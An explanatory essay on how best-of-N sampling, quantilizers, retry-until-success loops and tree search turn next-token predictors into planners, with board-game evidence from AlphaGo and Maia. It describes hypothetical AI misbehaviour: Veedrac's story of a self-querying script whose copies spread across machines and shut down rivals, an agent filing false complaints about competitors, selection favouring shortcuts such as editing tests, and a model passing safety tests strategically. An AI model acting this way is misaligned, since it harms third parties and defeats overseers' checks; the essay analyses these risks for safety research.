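# How long reasoning, tree search and agent scaffolds turn heuristic predictors into planners

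## Why learned heuristics look safer than search, and the objection

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It has learned what tends to come next from a vast amount of human writing. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. Nothing in this procedure compares finished replies with one another or works out what would happen if somebody acted on them. Like a language model, a network that takes in a chess position and outputs the move a good player would probably make is a next-step predictor. Both networks use heuristics, which are learned rules of thumb that pick a plausible step without working out its consequences.

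A planner generates several courses of action, estimates how each would turn out, and chooses by that estimate. This is search. If $s$ is the situation so far, a predictor draws its next step $a$ from a learned distribution $p(a \mid s)$. A searcher returns

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau),$$

where $C$ is a set of candidate plans and $V$ scores how a plan ends. What people usually do shapes $p$. It has no place in the formula for search, unless it gets in through the choice of $C$.

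People in AI safety disagree about how much this difference matters. Some hold that an AI made of human-like heuristics could be highly capable and still never find the extreme strategies that a search for the best outcome would. Others answer that heuristics become a search as soon as somebody combines them by chaining many steps together, drawing many samples and keeping the best, or wrapping the model in a scaffold. A scaffold is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and feedback.

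### The case for heuristics

Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* takes two terms from Bayesian statistics. A *direct* optimizer uses its computing power when it makes a choice, assessing particular trajectories and taking the one with the highest reward. An *amortized* optimizer uses its computing power mainly during training, when it learns a mapping from inputs to outputs that it later applies to make each choice.

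DragonGod (2023), in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, compared direct and amortized optimizers. Given only the rules and enough computing power, Monte Carlo tree search (a method that explores many lines of play and concentrates on the promising ones) can play chess or Go at a strongly superhuman level, whereas an amortized player must first be trained on millions of games. The difference most relevant to safety appears in unfamiliar situations, where a direct optimizer "can diverge arbitrarily from previous behavior", while an amortized one stays within what its learned function allows. GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, are amortized optimizers.

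In its strongest form, the safety argument is that the disasters people worry about come from plans that score extremely well by means nobody had in mind, and such plans are very rare among the things humans do. To find one, a system has to search a large space of possibilities at the time it acts and prefer the strange plan because of its score. A next-step predictor does neither, so the catastrophic plan never comes up and no filter has to catch it. Scale doesn't obviously change this, since a better predictor fits the data more closely, and the data came from people. The predictor also has no score to game, which matters if Alex Turner is right that an agent built to maximise a grader's verdict will end up exploiting the grader's errors.

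Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, doubted that pattern-matching could go far enough to be useful without turning into planning. He debated this with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander discussed their exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Ngo offered the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that recognises patterns without "searching for high-scoring results". Yudkowsky answered that no animal is only a visual cortex, but he conceded more about cats. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and it uses them the next time it pounces. This is amortized optimization, because the adjustments all help the cat catch the mouse as a result of the history that produced them, with no obvious search during the pounce.

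Ngo also proposed a system that takes a situation and a goal, possibly fictional ones, and only outputs a plan. Yudkowsky allowed that this would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. If the hypothetical situation it was given were the real world, he said, it would become the dangerous planner again without any internal change. That planner was "only one line of outer shell command away". A speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* likewise locates the problem in the search for plans rather than in the AI that decides and acts, because powerful plans are hard to find and it is hard to specify a search for them that leaves out the lethal ones.

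A defender of heuristics can accept all of that. Ngo's planner already searches, so its danger isn't evidence about systems that don't. To challenge the claim that heuristics are safer, an objector has to start with a predictor that doesn't search over plans and show how such a search could arise from it.

### A script that queries itself

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) tells a story about a developer who has built a very good text predictor and has a careful list of reasons for thinking it safe. According to the developer, the predictor has no wants, because training never rewarded it for gathering resources. It doesn't plan, because its thinking lasts for one pass through the network, equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of human thought, and nothing carries over. It has no information about what day it is or who is using it. It contains only special-purpose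 tricks that approximate a few steps of a general reasoning algorithm, not a general algorithm that somebody could run for longer.

The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names some online shops. The developer asks for a better way, and this time the model outputs a short shell script, which works as follows:

1. It sets up a note saying that this is part of a program to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that the program can query the model.
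2. It sends the model the note with a request for ideas, one per line.
3. For each idea, it queries the model again for code that would carry the idea out.
4. It runs the code.

On Veedrac's account, the model only needed to know that language models can write simple programs and that a helpful assistant would make use of that fact, so no hidden motive is needed to explain what it did. The model had no access to the command that actually starts it, and the command in the script is a plausible invention.

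In the story, the developer reads the script but doesn't run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the developer had. The code might have crashed, since errors pile up in generated code. (The printed script does misspell the variable that should carry each idea into the second query, so the model would receive an empty suggestion.) It might have sent thousands of emails or placed a dozen orders. Or one call might have returned a suggestion for improving the program itself, such as measuring the time left and passing it to later calls. To implement the suggestion, the next call has to write a new version of the parent program, whose own calls produce further improvements. Copies spread across every machine the shell can reach. Eventually one branch starts recording results in a database, becomes better coordinated than the others and shuts them down. By then the whole system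 is optimising ruthlessly for paperclips, although the model at its core is no smarter than at the start.

Replying to a reader under the post, Veedrac called agenthood "primarily a way to actualize power, rather than a source of it". The loop supplies almost no intelligence and only keeps calling the model that does. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the next most effective answer is to call another model. This differs a little from Yudkowsky's position as Veedrac understood it, which is a worry about search for the optimum. Veedrac worries about optimality in general, with search appearing once in training and again as a product of the model's answers.

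One commenter sharply criticized the post, complaining that it starts from a high-level intuition, builds elaborate explanations of it and then presents them as an argument. People grow confident in metaphors about consequentialism, the commenter wrote, and never examine them more deeply. The commenter objected in particular to the idea that agency and optimization power are independent, calling it clearly false on any reasonable definition. Veedrac answered that working out the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying them out (or wanting to). The commenter replied that an agent has to think while it executes, so it is misleading to picture the planning first and the agency afterwards. On this view, the famous one-line difference between an adviser and an agent holds in the limit but confuses people about realistic cases. Veedrac protested that in the story, too, the actions come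 one at a time, on demand.

The criticism seems right about the middle of the story. The script collects ideas and runs every one of them, without scoring them or dropping the bad ones. Selection begins only when a branch starts recording results and shutting down rival branches. Veedrac describes this without explaining what would make it likely or how the branch would tell good results from bad ones. The story also relies on the model being smart enough to foresee the errors.

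Another reader found a gap in the story's safety case too. A model isn't limited to what it can work out in one pass through the network, because it can write intermediate thoughts into its text and read them back. Veedrac thought this objection was on the right track but asked why a model would do that, when almost nothing in its training text encourages it. Developers have since encouraged it by training models to write long chains of thought.

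A mechanistic version of the objection would have to replace the narrated parts with measurements. It would have to establish how reliably a chain of typical steps stays on course as it gets longer, what does the scoring, and how well the score tracks the real outcome. It would also have to include how many samples the loop needs before its behaviour is no longer close to human behaviour. A loop that needs a billion samples is not much of a threat in practice, but one that needs sixteen might be. The model's weights would have to stay fixed throughout, because otherwise a change in the model, rather than the loop, could explain the result.

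### Five routes from text to goals

Someone on a forum asked how a program that outputs text could start pursuing goals in the world. One answer lists five routes, which differ a good deal in what they require.

| Route | How it works | What it takes beyond the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model continues a text in which an agent acts | A prompt, and something that carries out the output |
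| Conditioning on an outcome | The model fills in the action that led to a stated result: X happened at 8 pm because, at 7 pm, somebody did what? | A prompt, and something that carries out the output |
| Planning inside the network | Goal-directed computation arises in training because it improves prediction, then generalises unpredictably | Nothing: it would already be there |
| Reinforcement learning | Developers reward the model for achieving a goal | Further training, which changes the weights |
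| Outer loop | Code has the model predict the consequences of many actions, and selects by those predictions | Code |

Only the outer loop builds a search entirely out of calls to an unchanged model. Imitation and conditioning also leave the weights unchanged and need only a very thin wrapper, but neither compares options. Conditioning is more worrying than imitation because a prompt can specify a result that no human has ever achieved.

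According to the answer, imitation is the most common use of large models and not much of a safety risk if the person imitated is well-meaning. A reply added that imitation doesn't produce superhumanly clever actions even when the model imitates somebody malicious, which is a narrower version of the claim that heuristics are safer than search. But the answer also predicted that people would use conditioning, reinforcement learning and outer loops, because they get more done than imitation alone, especially once models surpass human ability. It described planning inside the network as the most speculative route, and the worst if it happened, because such a model might perform well in safety tests for strategic reasons.

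The questioner asked exactly where text becomes action. With imitation, conditioning and the outer loop, this happens in the scaffold, at the line of code that executes what the model wrote. Reinforcement learning is different because it changes the model, so Steven Byrnes treats imitation and training on outcomes as two separate sources of capability.

### Proposer, evaluator, selection rule

A search built around a model has three parts. The *proposer*, here the predictor, suggests possible next steps, moves or plans and gives each a probability. The *evaluator* scores these candidates. It can be a value network (trained to estimate who is winning), a reward model, a suite of software tests, the same language model acting as critic, or a real-world trial of the plan. The *selection rule* uses the scores to make a choice. It comes with an amount of compute, which depends on the number of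 candidates, steps ahead and rounds.

With one candidate, the evaluator has no effect, and the system behaves exactly like the predictor. The evaluator's influence grows with the number of candidates. With unlimited candidates, every plan to which the proposer assigns any probability eventually appears, and a rule that keeps the top scorer returns the one the evaluator scores highest. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to practically every string of text, so in that limit its human habits don't restrain which plan is chosen. Real budgets are finite, though, and how fast the restraint weakens at realistic budgets is an empirical question.

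In these terms, Veedrac's script has a proposer but no evaluator, and its selection rule is to run everything. It becomes a search only once the database lets later calls compare results.

The same parts help a system meet an older definition, quoted by DragonGod, in which an optimizer searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bare predictor may well not meet this definition, but a predictor combined with a loop and a test suite does. The combined system's objective is in the code, where anyone can read it. Concern about learned optimizers usually centres on an objective hidden in the weights, but a system built this way can be an optimizer without one.

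But the boundary between heuristics and search is not sharp. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" for a learned pattern that favours actions based on their predicted consequences. The favoured outcome can be as simple as a closing bracket after an opening one, and a system can have such patterns without having a coherent long-term goal. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Ngo, who posts as ricraz, objects to describing trained systems as *just* collections of small influences, the picture that proponents of "shard theory" favour. He sees a gradual spectrum from heuristic to agent, and thinks that low-level heuristics may combine to produce agents with consequentialist goals. Beren expected advanced AI to mix direct and amortized optimization, as humans do, because doing so is computationally efficient. If that is right, a pure predictor is a convenient starting point for the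 argument, but developers probably won't end up running one.

### What "anchored" can mean

Anchored search stays close to what the human-trained proposer would typically do. But "close" is ambiguous, and a system can be close in one respect while it is far away in another:

- *Step-anchored*: each step is one that a human might take.
- *Plan-anchored*: the whole plan is one that a human might follow.
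- *Norm-anchored*: the things that restrain humans, such as law, sympathy, shame and the fear of getting caught, still decide which plan wins.

Suppose a restaurant owner sets up an agent to raise the restaurant's position on a review site. The model proposes looking up the competitors, finding the city's form for hygiene complaints, drafting a complaint about one of them and sending it. People do each of these things every day. An inspector then closes that competitor for an afternoon. When the scaffold checks the ranking, the restaurant has gone up one place, so the loop repeats the procedure every week for the other sixty restaurants in the district, with new wording each time.

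Each step is still ordinary, so the search is step-anchored. But hardly any restaurateur would follow the whole plan, if only because it is so much work and somebody would notice, so the search is not plan-anchored. Nor is it norm-anchored, because the code only compared rankings, and the scruple that stops most people before the first false complaint played no part in the choice.

Other combinations occur too. An owner who bribes a single reviewer follows a plan that humans do use, but ignores human norms. A program that screens millions of candidate molecules does a search no chemist would have the patience for, but it can still apply the chemists' limits on toxicity when it selects one.

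Training on human text supports step anchoring fairly directly, since it rewards typical steps. But the heuristics claim is reassuring mostly because of norm anchoring. Some norm anchoring may well come with the steps, because a model that reasons in human prose will often write down human scruples. Whether those scruples affect the outcome depends on the evaluator. In the restaurant example, the model could have written "this seems unfair to the other owners" in every draft, and the ranking check would still have kept the complaints going.

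## How selecting among proposals moves behaviour away from the proposer

The simplest way to search with a predictor is best-of-$N$ sampling, which means drawing $N$ candidates from it, scoring them with an evaluator, and returning the one with the highest score. Developers use it widely because it needs no further training. The proposer would sometimes produce each of these candidates without selection, so selection only changes how often each one is returned. For a single round, there are exact limits on how large that change can be.

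### Best-of-N

A program can't return a candidate it never drew. If the proposer gives an output $y$ the probability $p(y)$, the chance that $y$ turns up at least once in $N$ draws is at most $N\,p(y)$. So the probability $\pi_N(y)$ that best-of-$N$ returns it satisfies

$$\pi_N(y) \le N\,p(y).$$

This also holds for classes of outputs, such as all plans that involve lying to a customer. If one proposal in a million belongs to that class, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a million, however highly the evaluator scores it. Returning such a plan half the time would take about 690,000 draws, even if such plans always scored highest. Uncommon plans are much easier to reach than plans this rare. If 5% of proposals belong to a class that always outscores the rest, best-of-16 returns one 56% of the time and best-of-64 returns one 96% of the time.

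Another limit concerns the average change over all outputs. The KL divergence of a distribution $\pi$ from the proposer $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For best-of-$N$ it is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The expression above can be derived by ranking all outputs by score, so that a single draw lands at a uniformly random position $u$ between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). The highest of $N$ draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, and averaging $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under that density gives the expression. It grows slowly with $N$, from 1.8 nats at 16 draws to 3.6 at 100, 5.9 at 1,000 and 12.8 at a million.

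Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression, which researchers had often treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound on it. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The better output can at most double in probability however many draws the program makes, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, while the expression grows without limit. The expression is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice among the $N$ draws.

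Long texts usually meet that condition, since a model hardly ever writes the same page twice. But two pages can describe the same plan in different words. Grouping the outputs by plan cannot increase the divergence between the distributions, so the figure for texts may exaggerate how far the distribution of plans has moved.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the output of best-of-$N$ beats a single fresh draw at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, by the evaluator's scores. The fresh draw wins only if it is the best of all $N+1$ draws. The bound is 94% at $N = 16$, so most of the gain in rank comes from the first 16 draws.

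We can also ask how many draws from the proposer it takes to match a better policy. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study this using *coverage*, the probability that an output of the better policy is at least $M$ times likelier under that policy than under the proposer. When most of the better policy's outputs are that much likelier, the number of draws $N$ must be on the order of $M$ to match it. They found that best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons, provided that the evaluator mostly ranks pairs of typical outputs correctly. Too large an $N$ still favours outputs that the evaluator overrates, so they penalise candidates that are unlikely under the proposer.

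### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the *quantilizer*, a rule that fixes the limit in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the rule. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to perform each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 10% if $q = 0.1$), keeping their relative probabilities.

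As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states formally, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier than before. A bound on harm follows directly. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which the utility function may leave out completely, and let $Q_q$ be the quantilizer's distribution. Then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

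A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the proposer's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If one restaurant owner in 5,000 would file false hygiene complaints about competitors, a 0.01-quantilizer over owners' plans would file them at most one time in 50, however highly the plan scored for its effect on the rankings. By the same argument, best-of-$N$ does at most $N$ times the proposer's expected harm.

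Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer have the same cap, but the quantilizer's choice beats 99.5% of the proposer's draws on average, against 99.0% for best-of-100. Taylor showed that quantilization is optimal among rules with its guarantee on cost. The two methods differ more as computing power grows. Going from a hundred samples to a million raises the cap on best-of-$N$ from a hundred to a million, while the quantilizer's cap stays at 100 and it can use the extra samples to estimate more accurately where the top 1% begins.

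The bound limits harm to a multiple of the harm the proposer already does, so its usefulness depends on the proposer's distribution. MIRI considers the objection that an agent content with good-enough results might build a maximizer to get them. It answers that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if such delegation is very unlikely under its distribution. That is not very reassuring for a language model, because a helpful programmer could plausibly have written Veedrac's self-querying script.

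Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If each decision can become at most 100 times more likely than under the proposer, a pair of decisions can become up to 10,000 times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to choosing a whole policy for a problem with many steps.

Carey found that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the hidden part of true performance, which is whatever the explicit score leaves out. Without that limit, human demonstrations could look harmless on average because large hidden benefits in some offset large hidden harms in others, and a quantilizer might select only the harmful ones. Copying the demonstrations would still have a performance guarantee, but quantilizing would not.

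He also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the goal was to stay upright and travel. A reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, trained on the human demonstrations with the highest scores, beat the reinforcement learners on true performance in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car out of a valley and at pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so these experiments give the theory only modest support.

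### Keeping only what succeeds

Many evaluators just report pass or fail, as a suite of software tests does. A program can then keep drawing until something passes. Suppose the proposer suggests an ordinary plan 99% of the time and a shortcut 0.1% of the time, and the remaining 0.9% of its suggestions never work. The shortcut, which might consist of editing the tests, works 90% of the time. If the ordinary plan works with probability $s$, Bayes' rule gives

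$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.99\,s}.$$

| How often the ordinary plan works | Average draws until a success | Shortcuts among the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 93 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 529 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,001 | 90% |

Every row uses the same proposer and selection rule, and only the difficulty of the task changes. On the easiest task, the successes look almost exactly like the proposer's ordinary behaviour. On a task where the ordinary plan works once in a thousand tries, nearly half of the successes are shortcuts.

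Retrying until something works amounts to quantilizing by results, with $q$ set by the overall success rate and not chosen by anyone. In the first row $q$ is about 0.5, so no plan can become more than about twice as likely. In the fourth it is about 0.0019, so the limit is a factor of 529, and the shortcut becomes 476 times as likely. Conditioning on the outcome in the prompt is meant to produce the same distribution without retrying.

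Limiting the number of draws reduces drift, because most attempts at hard tasks then fail. When the ordinary plan works once in a thousand tries, a program with 16 draws finds a plan that works only 3% of the time, and it returns a working shortcut 1.4% of the time. With 1,000 draws, it returns a working shortcut 40% of the time. On the easy task, the program stops after about two draws, so raising the limit to 1,000 makes no difference. Drift therefore depends on both the difficulty of the task and how much the program can search.

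When the evaluator gives graded scores, an easy task no longer protects against selecting shortcuts. If the evaluator scored a working shortcut above every ordinary success, perhaps because it finished faster, best-of-1,000 would return such a shortcut about 59% of the time, even when the ordinary plan works in half of all attempts.

The example assumes that the shortcut works equally well on hard tasks. That is reasonable for editing the tests, which has nothing to do with the problem the tests are about. It also assumes that the proposer doesn't suggest shortcuts more often when a problem looks hard, and if it does, the table is too optimistic. The calculation is simplest in odds:

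$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{0.001}{0.99} \times \frac{0.9}{s}.$$

If training makes the proposer suggest the shortcut a tenth as often, a tenfold drop in the ordinary plan's success rate exactly cancels the effect. Training that discourages shortcuts therefore moves the problem to harder tasks, where the ordinary plan succeeds less often.

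### Tree search

A tree search scores partial plans as well as finished ones. In AlphaZero, a game-playing program built on Monte Carlo tree search, a neural network gives each legal move $a$ a probability $p(a)$, known as its prior, and estimates how good a position is. The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network scores this position, and the program averages the score into the value $Q$ of every move along the path. At each position on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest

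$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}.$$

This is the PUCT rule. Here $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried move $a$ from this position, $N$ is the total of those counts, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. When the simulations run out, the program chooses its real move according to the visit counts.

AlphaZero's designers made the rule by hand, but it turns out to have a neat interpretation. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares of visits $\pi(a)$ approximately maximise

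$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{K + N},$$

where $K$ is the number of legal moves. The search pursues value and pays a penalty for leaving the proposer, and the weight of the penalty shrinks roughly as $c/\sqrt{N}$. A hundred times as many simulations make it about ten times lighter.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, write the weight as $c/\sqrt{N}$ and briefly explain the result. Apart from the 1 in the denominator, a move's PUCT score is the derivative of this objective with respect to the move's share of visits, so all the scores are equal at the optimum. PUCT keeps choosing the move with the highest score, which lowers that move's bonus, so the scores get closer together as the search goes on. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong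 and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, print the penalty with a plus sign and a weight that grows with $\sqrt{N}$, but both derivations give a minus sign and a shrinking weight.

Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay $+1$ or $-1$. One pays $+1$ with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the prior is even. The search keeps visiting the worse machine, but its share of visits falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $c = 1$, the formula gives a share of about 1.2% after 10,000 simulations.

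If all the moves appear equally good, PUCT visits them in proportion to their priors, so a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets its first visit after about 10,000 simulations, whatever the value of $c$. If the values differ, the wait can be much longer or shorter. In the version that Frankston and Howard describe, an untried move starts with a value of zero, on a scale that might run from $-1$ for a loss to $1$ for a win. With $c = 1$, the rare move waits for about a million simulations if the familiar moves have values of about 0.1, but only about a hundred if they have values of about $-0.1$, provided that there aren't many other untried moves ahead of it. So the search tries unlikely moves much sooner when the familiar moves look bad, just as a difficult task produced more shortcuts.

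The program can try a one-in-10,000 move after only a hundred simulations because it has a list of every legal move and doesn't need to draw the rare one by chance. A search over text usually has to sample its branches from the model first, so the cap of $N$ applies again.

Suppose the rare move gets its first visit after 10,000 simulations and has a value of 0.5, while every other move is worth 0. With $c = 1$, the bonuses of the well-explored moves are by then only about 0.01, far too small to make up the difference. If further visits confirm the value, practically every later simulation goes to the new move, which has half of all visits after 20,000 simulations in total and 90% after 100,000. Grill and colleagues considered this delay a weakness of AlphaZero and proposed computing the optimal shares directly from the values, which would give the new move about 98% as soon as the program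 had the estimate of 0.5. The prior controls when a move is first tried, but has very little influence once the search has found that the move is good.

### Why the direction of the penalty matters

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the penalty in tree search is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, with the proposer first. Most work on steering language models uses the other order. It looks for the distribution that maximises

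$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

where $r$ is the evaluator's score, or reward, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Its exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each output's new probability is proportional to its probability under the proposer times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring 0.5 more than the rest multiplies an output's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. An output that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 then comes up 1.5% of the time. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor, and the same output comes up 69% of the time.

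Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a language model, because that would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to approximate it by sampling. Soft best-of-$N$ draws $N$ candidates and picks one at random, giving more weight to higher scores. The paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, which keeps the top scorer but varies the number of draws at random. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats greater than that of the exact solution with the same average reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, aims at the same distribution by changing the model's weights. So we can't tell from the distribution of outputs alone whether search or training moved a system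 away from its original behaviour.

The order of the two distributions determines what the penalty discourages. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ is an average over what the search does, so it is large when the search often makes moves that the proposer rarely makes. Such moves hardly affect $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, which is an average over what the proposer does and instead penalises the search for abandoning the proposer's usual moves. The table gives the optimal share of a move whose value is 0.5 above all the others, with a penalty weight of 0.1.

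| Prior of the best move | Share under $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ | Share under $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 80% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 80% |

With the penalty that PUCT approximates, the share barely depends on the prior. The other 20% stays with the ordinary moves as a hedge, and it shrinks as the number of simulations grows. Once the values are known, the penalty in tree search barely favours moves that a human would find natural. Any protection against strange moves comes from the delay before the search first visits them.

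Jacob and colleagues wanted agents that are strong but still play like people. In chess and Go they used ordinary tree search and tuned $c$, since a very large $c$ reproduces the proposer and a $c$ near zero picks the move with the highest value. For Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once, they built a new algorithm with the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ imitates human players. We can only tell how human the resulting play looks by measuring it.

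But even with that order, a small divergence doesn't guarantee that rare actions stay rare, because it is only an average. A distribution within 1 nat of the proposer can take a one-in-a-million action more than 9% of the time. Best-of-6 also stays within 1 nat, but it takes that action at most 6 times in a million. Carey makes a related criticism of adding an imitation term to an optimization objective: the method can settle on an action that the demonstrators practically never took, in which case the demonstrations put no limit on the harm it might do. A quantilizer rules this out because it can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/q$.

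## What board games show about search built on human moves

Board games make it easiest to measure how far search moves a program away from human choices. Online servers record the moves of millions of people, so a researcher can give a program the same positions, vary the search, and count how often the program's first choice is the move the human played. This share is the program's *move-matching accuracy*. Good predictors of chess and Go moves match most players only 50% to 60% of the time, because people of the same strength often choose differently.

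### AlphaGo and move 37

Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a Go program that searches over moves proposed by a network trained to imitate human players. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games, and it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Finally, DeepMind trained a value network to predict who would win when the improved copy played itself.

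During a game, AlphaGo used a rule much like PUCT to choose which moves to explore. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a simulated game that a faster, cruder policy played to the end.

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when its moves were proposed by the policy network trained on human games than by the one trained through self-play, although the human-trained network was much the weaker player. They guessed that this was because humans consider "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. For evaluating positions, however, a value function derived from the self-play policy worked better than one derived from the human-trained policy. AlphaGo therefore used human habits to choose which moves to consider, and a value function learned from machine play to judge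 the results. A forum post, *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, describes this as "stapling an adaptation executor" (roughly, a bundle of habits) to a maximizer. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a human-trained proposer will keep a system humanlike, because a developer who only wants strength may have good reason to keep the human proposer and replace the human evaluator.

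In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of anyone playing the program's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui says in a Google Arts & Culture exhibit that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculation of what a human player would do. About 325 of the board's 361 points were empty at the time, so AlphaGo rated the move about 30 times less likely than if the player had picked an empty point at random. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that the search must have found a very high value for the move to overcome such a low prior probability.

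Move 37's probability of 1 in 10,000 doesn't justify Fan Hui's claim that no experienced human would ever have played it. If 200 of the empty points each had that probability, a human would play one of them in about one position in fifty. They would rarely pick the one that wins, but Lee did in the fourth game, when his 78th move helped him beat AlphaGo. Google DeepMind put that move's probability at 1 in 10,000 too. Search took AlphaGo far from what people typically play, but a very strong player might still find such moves.

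### Varying the weight of human habit

AlphaGo's designers wanted to win, so they had no reason to measure how human its play remained. Jacob and colleagues measured this in chess using Maia, a family of networks that imitate players on the website Lichess. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which runs from roughly 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals. Maia1100, Maia1500 and Maia1900 each learned from about 10 million games between players rated within the 100 points above the number in its name. Each network predicts both the next move and the winner. For Go, the researchers trained a similar network on about 73,000 professional games and tested it on about 6,500 later ones. In both games, the proposer and the evaluator were learned from human play.

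Jacob and colleagues used AlphaZero's search with only 50 playouts (simulations) per move. They varied the constant $c$ in PUCT; a lower $c$ makes the choice depend more on the evaluator. The table gives the percentage of human moves matched and the percentage of games won against the same network without search, counting draws as half a win.

| | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
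|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100, moves matched | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia1500, moves matched | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia1900, moves matched | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go network, moves matched | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Maia1900, games won | – | 72.2 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Go network, games won | – | 73.2 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 96.4 |

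In every row of matched moves, the program matches human moves more often with a little search, but less often when the search gives a lot of weight to the evaluator. With $c=1$, Maia1900 with search wins 92.2% of its games against the version without search and also predicts human moves slightly better.

Search can make a network trained on human moves both stronger and more human-like, because pure imitation produces a weaker player than the people it imitates. Maia1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the players it learned from, except in the fastest games, where those players have little time to think. Search also improves its predictions more when people have longer to think. The gain is 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and around 2 points in the slowest ones, though the slow games are few and the figures noisy. A little search supplies some of the planning that human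 players do and the network missed.

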